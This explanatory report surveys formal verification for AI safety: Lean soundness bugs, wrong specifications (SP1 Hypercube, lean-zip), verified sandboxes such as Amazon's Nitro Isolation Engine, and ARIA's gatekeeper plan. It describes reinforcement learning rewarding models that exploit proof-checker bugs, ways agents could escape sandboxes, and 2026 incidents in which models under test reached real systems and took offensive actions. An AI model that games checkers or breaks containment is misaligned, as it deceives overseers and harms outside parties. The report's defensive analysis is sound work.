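AI companies have a particular reason to worry about soundness bugs because they train models on Lean with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its proof. A model that happens to exploit a soundness bug gets the same reward as one that proves the theorem, and training then makes it more likely to exploit the bug again. Enough of this training could produce a model that is skilled at fooling both proof checkers and the people who read proofs.

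Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to, only publicity stunts designed to look that way. But agents are able to write such exploits. OpenAI's agents wrote two different ones for one of the August bugs during a search for weaknesses.

Max von Hippel, a formal-methods researcher, has bet a Lean specialist at the Mathlib Initiative $256 that within a year someone will post a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that experts will be slow to detect. He wins if the proof passes Comparator and at least two experienced Lean programmers who examine and discuss it on Lean's forum need at least 48 hours to discover the flaw. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement.

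Von Hippel bases his case on incentives. Theorem proving is an excellent domain for reinforcement learning, a lot of money is going into it, and reinforcement learning has regularly produced models that cheat. His experience in computer security also makes him sceptical of any claim that software has no holes left. Hardware attacks such as row-hammer bypass assumptions nobody thought to question.

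His opponent agrees that AI systems will cheat and that Lean has more soundness bugs, but disagrees with him about detection. Lean lets experts write small programs that inspect a proof in many different ways, and a trick that fools the checker rarely looks normal in every inspection. If someone writes out the bad definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the checker. Tampering with Lean also requires a few distinctive commands that a text search can find. Because Comparator exports the proof as plain data, experts can examine it in a fresh copy of Lean without running any of the attacker's code.

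The Collatz case favours the opponent, since anyone who reviewed that proof, including Claude, could see the trick. But Kumar was not trying very hard to hide it, and a short exploit buried in 100 million lines would be much harder to find. Von Hippel is probably most likely to win through a wrong statement. Wrong statements also count under the bet, the opponent admits to having thought less about them, and none of the defences described so far would stop one.

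### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a Lean statement that looks like the conjecture but is easy to prove. It requires only that the sum of two primes minus the target be zero. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0 and 3 + 3 counts as a way of making 20. The same pair works for every even target from 6 up. In December 2026, Comparator's website ran six checkers on the proof, and all six accepted it. The proof is valid, so running more checkers would not have revealed that the statement differs from the conjecture.

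Karazoupis set out to mislead, but mismatches also arise without intent to deceive. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, some of them came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader could easily assume that a paper's checked Lean code proves its main theorem.

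Reading the statement is the obvious remedy, and it takes minutes for a one-line theorem, but some statements are far longer. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To understand what the proof establishes, a reader has to read about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it. That is reasonable evidence for a famous theorem, but not for new software, where nobody knows in advance which theorems should be true.

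Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) raise a related problem in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean may produce a different argument that also works, in which case passing Lean's check doesn't show that the written proof is right. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem an algorithm can solve. A mismatch between the two arguments matters a great deal to mathematicians who want to learn from the written one, but less to someone verifying software, who only needs the right formal statement and some proof of it.

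Shuvendu Lahiri, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, uses the term "intent formalization" for turning what a person wants into something a machine can check. This is hard to automate because the result has to match an intention that exists only in someone's head. Suppose a user asks for a function that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, it could return 1, 2, 3 or just 1, 3. Either reading can be specified precisely, and a program can be proved to meet it. The user may never have thought about the difference, but can choose immediately when shown the two results. Concrete examples let people judge a specification without reading formulas, but they resolve only the ambiguities that a person or program raises.

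AI systems are unreliable at this task when left alone. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that got 89.5 per cent of its Lean versions of graduate-level mathematics to compile, but only 60.5 per cent had the right meaning. In another test they describe, researchers gave AI translators a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). One translator silently made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. Having another AI system review the specifications helps only partly. In a study of specifications for Rust programs, the AI reviewers missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

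### SP1 Hypercube: 62 instructions announced, 51 proved

An impossible assumption of this kind turned up in a commercial product. SP1 Hypercube, made by Succinct Labs, runs a program and produces a cryptographic certificate that the run was correct, so others can trust the result without repeating the run. It has a set of equations for every RISC-V machine instruction and accepts a step of the program if the numbers describing that step satisfy them. If the equations for addition were too weak, someone could obtain a certificate for a run that computed 2 + 2 as 5.

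In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and the security company Nethermind had verified 62 instructions in Lean against the official RISC-V specification. The theorem for each instruction has roughly this form, where r is the row of numbers describing the step and s is the state of the machine before it:

r satisfies the equations and r matches s ⇒ SP1(r, s) = RISC-V(s)

The proofs are meant to show that if SP1 accepts a step, the machine ends up in the state that the official specification requires. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) checked the published proofs and found complete, correct ones for 51 of the 62.

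| What was wrong | Instructions |
|---|---|
| No theorem | 3 |
| Unfinished proof | 2 |
| Unfinished proof and wrong specification | 4 |
| Assumptions that contradict each other | 1 |
| An assumption that excludes valid inputs | 1 |

The contradiction arose because one theorem included an assumption copied by mistake from a neighbouring instruction, so it required the same number to be both 0 and 1. Lean accepted the proof, but it established nothing because no number can meet that requirement. The equations were correct, and the intended theorem was easy to prove once the mistake was fixed. The four wrong specifications were for instructions that load two or four bytes from memory, but their theorems compared them with the instruction that loads one byte.

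A real bug affected some of the excluded inputs. RISC-V has an instruction that adds two numbers, sets the last binary digit of the sum to zero, and jumps to the resulting address. SP1 left out the second step. The theorem assumed that the plain sum was already a multiple of 4, so it did not cover the programs that would have exposed the omission. SP1 crashed on those programs. The bug could not produce a false certificate, but an attacker might have used it to halt a service. The official RISC-V test suite revealed the bug, and Succinct fixed it in its next release.

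Even if the proofs had been perfect, the theorems would not have ruled out such crashes. They show only that every step SP1 accepts is correct, so a system that accepted nothing would satisfy them all. They also cover only individual steps, and the machinery that joins those steps into a complete run remained unverified. Succinct's announcement listed that machinery among its assumptions. Gunton credits the company for listing its assumptions but still finds the announcement significantly misleading.

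After the test suite exposed the jump bug, Alex Hicks had an AI agent audit the other theorems. The agent listed each theorem with its assumptions and judged whether they were reasonable given the RISC-V specification. The audit found the contradictory assumptions and the wrong specifications, which Gunton thinks a manual review of the assumptions alone would have missed. So AI can help check specifications as well as write them, at least when there is an official document to compare them with.

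Nethermind wrote the proofs for the arithmetic and logic instructions and got 40 of 41 right. Succinct handled the jump and memory instructions in-house and had complete proofs for 11 of 21.

### Bugs beyond the proofs: the lean-zip test

In April 2026, Gopinathan tested lean-zip, the data compressor that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* gives one of its main theorems. For any data x under 1 gigabyte and any compression level:

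decompress(compress(x, level)) = x

Gopinathan asked Claude to attack the verified code, after removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn it was verified and give up early. Claude found two bugs over the course of the work, in which it ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, executing the program nearly 106 million times, and wrote 48 malicious files modelled on past attacks against zlib, a widely used C library that does the same job as the verified code.

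One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip used that number without checking it. A tiny file with an absurdly large recorded size made the program request more memory than the computer had, and crash. The ordinary unzip program first compares the recorded size with the actual size of the file.

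The other bug was more serious because it was in Lean's run-time software, which every compiled Lean program uses. When a program requested a block of memory of a certain extreme size, the size calculation overflowed and the software reserved a tiny block instead. The program then wrote past the end of that block, a kind of error that attackers use to take over machines. Every version of Lean released up to then had the bug, and it affected verified programs as well as unverified ones.

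Claude found no memory errors in the code that the agents had written in Lean. This is impressive, since zlib has had such errors for decades, but the theorem above explains only part of the result. It covers files that lean-zip has compressed itself, whereas an attacker would send files made some other way. For those files, the protection came largely from the Lean language, which makes it difficult to read or write outside a block of memory. Gopinathan compares the result with a 2011 study of the verified C compiler CompCert. The study found bugs in the unverified part that reads source code but none in the verified optimisation passes.

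Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that one of Lean's text functions could return a different result when compiled than its mathematical definition gives. The security company found the mismatch while trying out an AI code-review tool. Lean has an option that speeds up proofs by running compiled code and trusting the answer. With that option on, the mismatch produced a contradiction, which allowed a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long. Users can check whether a proof relied on compiled code by having Lean list the axioms behind it. This check doesn't warn people who run verified Lean programs, because their theorems describe the definition while their computers run the compiled version. Lean's developers fixed the memory fault behind the mismatch in about three hours and the rest within five days.

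### Which failures more checking can remove

Soundness bugs are the easiest of these failures to reduce, because people can run a second checker on a proof without understanding the theorem. For someone who uses several current checkers, including a verified one, an undetected soundness bug is now among the less likely reasons for a verified system to fail. Bugs in compilers and run-time software can also be reduced with more work. Fuzzers found one in the software around lean-zip within a day, and de Moura wants to verify parts of Lean's compiler.

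More checking would have helped with specifications too. Ordinary tools could have flagged all 11 faulty SP1 instructions. Lean can list the theorems that depend on unfinished proofs, which would have exposed six of the instructions, and a short script could have found the three that had no theorem. A team can catch contradictory assumptions by requiring one concrete example that satisfies them all. The official tests caught the faulty jump instruction. But much of this depends on RISC-V having an official specification and test suite. A sandbox for an AI agent has neither, and a tool can't flag a missing theorem unless someone has listed the theorems that should exist.

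People also have to decide which failures to accept. Compilers almost never produce the jumps that SP1 mishandled, so a company could reasonably leave that bug unfixed and document it. But developers of the Ethereum blockchain are considering systems like SP1, and Gunton argues that Ethereum needs full compliance with the standard, because relying on tests to catch unsupported programs is too fragile for infrastructure that so much depends on.

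## Could a verified sandbox contain an AI agent?

A verified sandbox could make it much harder for an AI agent to break out of the machine it runs on. Amazon has rented out servers with partly verified isolation since June 2026. But a sandbox cannot limit the harm an agent does with access its owner has given it. Most of the incidents AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 began with access people had granted or left open by mistake.

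### What agents run inside today

On Linux, a program opens files, connects to servers and does nearly everything else through about 340 kinds of system call to the kernel. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) gives the kernel's length as 40 million lines of C, about 4,000 times that of seL4. Any one machine uses only part of that code, but a bug in a part the agent can reach may be enough for it to take over the machine. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the kernel they let the agent reach.

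The lightest kind of sandbox is a set of limits on a process. The agent runs as an ordinary program, and Linux blocks certain requests, such as writing to files outside the project folder. Coding tools such as Cursor and OpenAI's Codex work this way. The Linux kernel both enforces these limits and carries out the permitted requests, so a bug in how it handles a permitted request can let the agent bypass them.

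A container, such as one run by Docker, gives the agent its own view of the machine's files, processes and network. Docker's default settings block 40 to 50 system calls, but the remaining calls, about 300, still go to the kernel that all containers on the machine share.

gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel in between. This is an ordinary program in the language Go, which prevents most memory errors. It handles about 200 of the system calls itself and makes only about 70 kinds of call to the real kernel. An attacker has to break gVisor first and then find a bug in Linux that those 70 calls can reach.

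A small virtual machine gives the agent its own Linux kernel. The agent can take over that kernel and still be confined, because the processor keeps the virtual machine's memory separate from everything else. The boundary depends on the processor and two programs. The hypervisor manages virtual machines and is usually part of the host's Linux kernel. The virtual machine monitor imitates the disks and network cards that the inner kernel expects. Both programs are far smaller than the full Linux kernel, but neither is verified in common products such as Firecracker.

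WebAssembly is a program format that avoids system calls altogether. Its code can only call functions that the host provides, and a runtime (the program that executes the code) enforces this. The runtime is small enough for a proof to be realistic. In 2022, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built vWasm, a WebAssembly compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces stays inside its sandbox. However, software has to be compiled specially for WebAssembly, which is awkward for an agent that installs whatever tools it needs.

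Even a strong sandbox gives limited protection if part of the agent runs outside it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares two agent frameworks. IronClaw runs tools in a WebAssembly sandbox when the agent calls them directly, but not when the agent calls them through an MCP server, a common connector between agents and outside tools. NemoClaw puts the whole agent in a sandbox, which avoids most gaps of this kind.

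Isolation also has to be combined with control over the network. In July 2026 Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, tried two attacks on the same coding agent in three set-ups. One attack tried to send out the agent's secrets, and the other exploited a flaw in the Linux kernel. A virtual machine alone stopped only the kernel attack, and a network policy alone stopped only the theft of secrets. The set-up with both stopped both attacks.

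### The parts of a containment layer

A full containment layer has at least eight parts. The table lists them from the hardware up.

| Part | Status | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and other hardware | Unverified | Every proof below assumes that it works |
| Isolation kernel, which keeps programs or virtual machines apart | Verified or partly verified | seL4 (on one processor core), SeKVM (research), Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine (partly) |
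| Virtual machine monitor | Unverified | Firecracker |
| Device drivers | Unverified | Linux's drivers, NVIDIA's graphics driver |
| Network filter | Verified in one project | A firewall from ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme |
| Permission rules, which decide what an agent may do | Partly verified | Cedar (a model of it), PocketFlow (a small agent framework) |
| Storage for passwords and keys | Unverified | Airlock (a research design) |
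| Configuration | Unverified | Whatever people set up for each deployment |

An unverified part is dangerous only if an agent can gain something by breaking it. On seL4, for example, a virtual machine monitor is an ordinary program with a few capabilities, and an agent that took it over would gain only those capabilities. Drivers are harder to confine because many devices can write directly to memory.

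The verified parts come from separate projects with different proof tools: Isabelle/HOL for seL4 and Amazon's engine, Lean for Cedar, and Dafny for PocketFlow. A company that installed several of them would have a theorem about each part but none about the whole layer. An agent might still escape through a mismatch between two parts, for instance if the network filter and the network driver read different bytes of a message as its address.

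### Amazon's isolation engine

Cloud providers run many customers' virtual machines on one computer and have to stop each from reading the others' memory. At Amazon this was the job of the Nitro Hypervisor, which was hard to verify because it also schedules virtual machines, moves them between computers and handles devices. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, the company therefore moved the isolation code into a small new program, the Nitro Isolation Engine, and removed privileges from the rest of the hypervisor.

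To give a new virtual machine memory that another customer has just released, the hypervisor must now go through the engine, which checks the request and makes sure the old contents are gone. An attacker who took over the hypervisor could still refuse to run a customer's machine, but could not read its memory unless the engine also failed.

Amazon's engineers wrote the engine in a restricted version of Rust and proved in Isabelle/HOL that it meets its specification. They also proved integrity and a form of noninterference, the property behind seL4's confidentiality theorem. Their form of noninterference makes an exception for information that a virtual machine has permission to release. The specifications and proofs come to about 330,000 lines.

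The engine runs on Amazon's Graviton5 processor, which has 192 cores, while seL4's proofs assume one. Cores that run at the same time can interfere with one another, so they use locks to take turns. Mulligan (2025) reports in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that the team proved those locks correct separately, with two other tools. Amazon Science has promised to explain later how the team reasons about concurrent code.

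The proof does not yet cover the whole engine. Mulligan's announcement in December 2025 described correctness "for all operations", but a 2026 conference talk by Chong, Dockins and colleagues gave a narrower list: the core requests for managing virtual machines, power management, various utility requests and part of the handling of memory faults. They had not yet verified the management of devices or of interrupts, the signals devices send to the processor when they need a response. The omission of device management is important because a device that can write anywhere in memory could break the isolation.

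Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* lists the Rust compiler and the hardware among the things that customers still have to trust. Amazon plans to let outsiders inspect the code and proofs. Until they can, customers also have to rely on Amazon's description of what the theorems cover.

Amazon reduces timing leaks with a simpler method than the time protection that Sison's group is trying to prove for seL4. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, two customers' virtual machines never share a processor core's nearest caches. This removes one family of leaks but leaves some hardware idle.

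Columbia Engineering had already announced SeKVM, a research hypervisor with a security proof for multiprocessor machines, in 2021. Amazon's contribution was to put a verified hypervisor into an ordinary commercial service, where an AI company can rent it without employing anyone who understands Isabelle. seL4 can also host virtual machines, but it requires much more from its users, and its integrity and confidentiality theorems do not cover the 32-bit Arm version with virtual machine support.

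An AI company could give each agent its own virtual machine on Amazon's servers. The theorems would be good evidence that one agent cannot read or change another's machine through the verified operations. This isolation would not restrict what an agent sends over its own network connection.

### Keeping the guard out of the agent's reach

Many agent frameworks have a supervisor, a program that checks the agent's requests, holds its passwords and records what it does. If the supervisor runs on the same kernel as the agent, an agent that takes over the kernel can switch off the checks and rewrite the records.

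*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent and its supervisor in two virtual machines that the hardware isolates from each other and from the host. The agent's machine has no network card or disk, only two connections to the supervisor's machine, one for network traffic and one for files. To log in to a supplier's website, for example, the agent sends a request to the supervisor, which checks the address, adds the password and forwards the request, so the agent never sees the password. If the agent takes over its own kernel, it still has only those two connections.

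This closely resembles the arrangement of agent, filter and driver that seL4 would enforce with capabilities, but nobody has verified Airlock. Its users have to trust the processor, its firmware and everything in the supervisor's machine, including a whole kernel. Abdollahi and colleagues also exclude denial of service, physical attacks and misuse of services the agent has permission to use.

On a development board that approximates the intended hardware, file access slowed by less than 15 per cent, but network throughput fell by 51 to 70 per cent. The researchers expect this to have little effect on typical agent tasks. That is plausible for an agent that mostly exchanges text with a model, but not for one that moves large datasets. Verification could begin with the firmware that connects the two machines and the code that handles the agent's requests, because every attack from inside must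 pass through one of them.

### What a sandbox theorem could guarantee

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, set out a theorem of the kind that a contained agent would need. They treat the agent as a source of arbitrary actions a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. Each action moves the containment layer from one state to the next and may have an effect outside, such as reading a file or sending a message. The theorem has this form:

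for every sequence of actions and every step i: Π(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ)

Here sᵢ₋₁ and sᵢ are the states before and after the step, eᵢ is the effect, and Π is the policy, a formula that is true only of permitted steps. Since the policy can refer to the state, it can include cumulative limits, such as no more than ten refunds a day.

The proof assumes nothing about the AI model. Moon and Varshney wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and represented the model as a function that has no code and may return any action. Unlike safety training and monitoring, the proof therefore offers a guarantee that applies equally to a careless model and to a brilliant one trying to escape, and that remains valid when the company installs a more capable model.

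They proved a theorem of this form for PocketFlow, a very small framework that turns a model's output into actions. Its agent can request four kinds of action. The policy lets the agent read files only in one folder, use only approved tools and take no more than a set number of steps. AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked each path through the program in at most 2.5 seconds.

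One of their experiments produced a vacuously true theorem, like the one with contradictory assumptions in SP1 Hypercube. Their specification template had no field that matched what a second agent, built to look up documents, could do. When the AI could see that agent's code, it left the nearest field blank, so the safety rule about that field held because it had nothing to apply to. The specification passed all three of the researchers' quality checks, and Dafny accepted the proof.

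The theorem also depends on what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, meaning that everything the agent does to the outside world goes through the verified framework. The framework runs on Python, an operating system and usually a sandbox, and a bug in any of these could let the agent bypass it.

The theorem also guarantees less when the list of permitted actions is broader. A customer-service agent might only need to look up orders, issue refunds and reply, but a coding agent needs to run arbitrary commands. Permitting that allows almost anything, so the underlying sandbox has to contain the agent. Verified frameworks therefore suit agents with narrow jobs, while coding agents would benefit more from verified isolation.

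### What an agent can do within its permissions

Suppose a company has proved that its entire containment layer enforces a policy that lets the agent read the customer database and send messages to approved suppliers. If the agent sends customer records to a supplier, the policy permits each step and the theorem still holds.

Forbidding this requires a policy about where data came from as well as where it is going. CaMeL, a research system for language-model agents, uses such a policy. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes how the system splits work between two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize an email and send the summary to a colleague. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone. A second model reads the email and returns its contents in a fixed format. CaMeL labels those contents with their origin and checks the labels against a rule before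 it uses any tool. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward everything to a stranger, the planning model never reads it.

According to Tallam and Miller, this protection limits CaMeL to completing 67 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for such agents, because by default CaMeL refuses any tool call that contains untrusted data. Using two models also roughly doubles the number of model calls. Tallam and Miller work for a security company and propose their own additions to CaMeL, but these drawbacks follow from CaMeL's design.

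CaMeL's safeguards are not verified either. Tallam and Miller suggest rewriting its plans in a small formal language so that someone could prove noninterference. The proof would also have to cover indirect leaks. For example, a plan might fetch a harmless web page a number of times equal to a secret value, and anyone who counted the visits would learn the value.

The permission language Cedar has a stronger basis, because Amazon has proved properties of a Lean model of it. But those proofs concern how Cedar applies its rules, and a company can still write a bad rule. For example, a rule that allows refunds of up to $100 does not stop an agent from issuing a thousand of them unless someone also limits the total.

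Some harms, such as lies, do not fit into rules about actions. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their theorem because enforcing such a policy would require interpreting what the agent's words mean. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) makes a similar distinction between claims about isolation, which a sandbox can support, and other claims about an AI system, which need their own evidence.

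### Speed, compatibility and graphics processors

Agents often run dozens of short commands a minute, so a sandbox's startup time can matter. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) reports startup times of about 6 milliseconds for its own process sandbox, 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker. An agent that ran 30 commands a minute, each in a new sandbox, would wait 9 seconds of every minute with Docker and about a fifth of a second with Sandlock. But Sandlock relies on the host's Linux kernel to enforce its limits, which puts it among the options with the most unverified code.

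Companies can avoid most of this delay by keeping one virtual machine running for the whole task or by restoring a saved copy, which takes milliseconds. Start-up time is therefore a weak argument against stronger isolation.

Compatibility also favours virtual machines, because the agent gets a normal Linux system and its tools need no changes. gVisor now runs a lot of software, but some of it needs adjustment. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran three agents, their web browsers and the models behind them in gVisor sandboxes. They had to assign network addresses by hand for one set of tools because the usual method of finding other containers by name did not work.

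Graphics processors (GPUs), which AI models run on, are a harder problem because their drivers are large and unverified. In Perot and Chen's set-up, NVIDIA's driver runs on the host, outside the sandbox, and programs inside gVisor send requests to it. A bug in the driver could therefore expose the host. Firecracker keeps its code small partly by not supporting direct access to a physical GPU from a virtual machine. Larger virtual machine monitors such as QEMU support this, which lets the driver run inside the virtual machine. But the GPU can still access memory directly, so isolation depends on hardware and firmware that nobody has verified.

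Many agents do not need a GPU in the sandbox, because the model can run on one machine while the agent's commands run in a sandbox on another, with a restricted connection between them. Anthropic now asks outside testers to use this arrangement by default for cybersecurity evaluations. The sandbox is allowed to connect only to the model's interface, and the access keys stay outside the sandbox.

This leaves two cases without a good answer. An agent that does AI research needs its own GPUs to train and run models. A company that wants to stop a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from leaking has to protect the GPU servers that hold them. A verified sandbox around the agent's commands would protect those servers from attacks through the sandbox, but the servers' own software would remain unverified.

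### Would it have prevented the incidents of summer 2026?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed several cases in which models under test had acted on real systems outside their tests. These cases help test how useful verified isolation would be, because a proof could cover isolation code but not access that people had granted.

- In July, OpenAI's agents reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after a failure in a shared package service that their sandboxes had permission to use, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).
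- The three cases that Anthropic reported in July happened because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment online, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains.
- In the case that the UK institute reported in August, the testers had deliberately given Anthropic's model internet access.
- OpenAI (2026) attributed incidents at two outside testers partly to the testers' configurations and controls.

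Isolation code clearly played a part only in the OpenAI case. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July the agents found a flaw in a Linux machine underneath the test environment, after they had already reached Hugging Face. Verified isolation might have protected OpenAI's own systems at that stage, but it would not have prevented the breach at Hugging Face.

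OpenAI's case also shows that any service a sandbox can reach becomes part of the containment layer. A general-purpose package service has far too many features to verify easily. A small read-only store of approved packages would be a much better candidate for verification, because its specification could be short.

Proof can also rule out some misconfigurations. Before each test, a tool can check the actual settings against a rule such as "no route leads from this environment to the internet". This would take far less work than verifying a kernel, and it might have caught the open connection at Anthropic's partner. But both organisations would first have had to agree on the rule, and the error began with a misunderstanding between them. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks testers to verify their configuration before every evaluation.

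Anthropic also searched the records of its recent internal tests. In the tests that ran in its own sandbox software, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, but no case of a model breaking the sandbox boundary to reach outside systems.

These cases probably understate how much verified isolation will matter. An agent with an open internet connection has no reason to attack the hypervisor. As companies close the easy escape routes, persistent agents are more likely to try the hard ones, and models are getting better at finding flaws in unverified code. Anthropic has moved its riskiest internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and now has its own models look for ways to escape it.

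Verified isolation would not have helped in the UK institute's case, because the model already had internet access. Its actions online depended on the model itself. Anthropic later edited an incident transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. For tests that need internet access, Anthropic plans to work with testers to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its assigned task.

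## Why did ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme change what it was building?

A sandbox limits what an AI agent can reach, but it does not check what the agent does with that access. In 2024 the UK funding agency ARIA launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to build a gatekeeper that would allow an AI system's actions only with a checked proof that they were unlikely to harm anyone. By mid-2026 ARIA had dropped its plan to demonstrate a gatekeeper and was concentrating on proof tools and verified security software. It changed course because general AI models had improved faster than it expected and the international agreement it had hoped for looked less likely.

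### A proof about consequences

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world outside it;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which shows how far the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

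A specification in the Safeguarded AI programme can mention blackouts or injuries, whereas one for a message filter mentions only addresses. The world model therefore has to describe power stations and people as well as programs.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10. Standardised tests of an AI model reach level 2. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the developers know how much of the system's behaviour they have not yet covered. A proof that the probability of failure is below some limit reaches level 9.

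David Dalrymple also directed the ARIA programme. The first programme thesis, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, combined the three parts in a gatekeeper, which would work roughly as follows:

1. AI models of about human ability help experts write the world model and the specification, and people review every change.
2. Engineers train a more powerful model to become a controller for one task, in a way that makes its behaviour easier to verify.
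3. An AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and a verified proof checker examines the result.
4. If the proof checker accepts the proof, the controller goes into use.

A gatekeeper could also check each plan while the controller is running, which helps when there are too many possible situations to cover in advance. Either way, the condition is:

∀ C ∈ I : P(unsafe | C) ≤ p

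Here C is one set of starting conditions, I contains all the starting conditions the controller might face, and p is the agreed limit on the probability of harm.

### Balancing an electricity grid

Dalrymple suggested grid balancing as an early use. Operators have to match supply to demand at every moment, but they cannot tell exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil-fuel plants ready. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* puts the UK's balancing costs at over £3 billion a year. An AI controller that could prove a smaller reserve was enough would save some of that money.

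In a simplified, invented case, the controller is planning the next hour. According to the world model, demand will average 30 gigawatts (GW), with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.5 GW. The largest power station, which supplies 1 GW, may fail. "Unsafe" means that demand exceeds supply, and the limit p is 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴.

| Planned supply | Chance of a shortage if every station runs | Chance of a shortage if the largest fails | Gatekeeper's decision |
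|---|---|---|---|
| 32 GW | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻² | Reject |
| 33 GW | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Accept |

The gatekeeper rejects the 32 GW plan because the condition must hold for every C in I, and one of those is the loss of the largest station. The model gives no probability for that loss, so the plan has to be safe whether or not it happens. The model does give a probability distribution for demand, and Dalrymple wanted a modelling language that could handle both kinds of uncertainty. A real proof would be much harder, since it would have to cover thousands of components and the decisions of a neural network.

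The limit also needs a time period. If the risk of a shortage is 3 × 10⁻⁵ in each hour and the hours are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is roughly one in four.

The thesis gives a more careful example of a specification, which in words reads:

P(someone is harmed under the controller who would not have been harmed if it had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

With this wording, a storm that would have cut off a village anyway does not count against the controller. But a lot depends on what "done nothing" means. If it means leaving every power station at its present output, everyone would soon lose power as demand rose in the evening. Almost no harm would then count against the AI controller, and a terrible controller could pass. The specification would need a better baseline, such as the control system the grid uses today.

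### The agreement that the gatekeeper was supposed to make possible

When the programme began, The Next Web (2024) reported that ARIA intended to have a proof of concept in one field by the programme's end. Dalrymple's larger aim was to persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only inside such safeguards, until the safeguards had helped build defences against rogue AI.

Dalrymple modelled this choice as a game. If the safeguards take too long to develop or deliver too little value in the meantime, each player does better by racing ahead. Cooperation becomes a rational choice if they take less than 15 years to develop and the safeguarded systems deliver more than 5 per cent of the value of unrestricted AI. In a later version of the thesis, Dalrymple placed current perceptions at 30 years and 3 per cent, and estimated that a successful programme would move them to 13 years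 and 6 per cent. Those figures are rough guesses and only narrowly clear the thresholds, so the plan had little room for error even on its director's own assumptions.

### Can a world model be accurate enough?

The main objection is that no world model is good enough to support proofs about physical or social harm. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that engineers have never had such a proof for any machine in the real world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain software faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk, so even flawless software would have left most of it.

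Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI system that would verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson argues that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating the virus in a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data. Researchers who mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes.

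The specification raises a separate problem. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that any specification of an ambiguous concept such as "harm" is necessarily incomplete. Dickson gives the example of a genuine photograph that misleads people because someone posted it out of context.

Even harm to other software is difficult to rule out. A commenter in the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accepts that people could prove a program safe from attack. Proving that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database is harder, because the model would have to include that database and everything else the program might reach.

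### The defenders' reply

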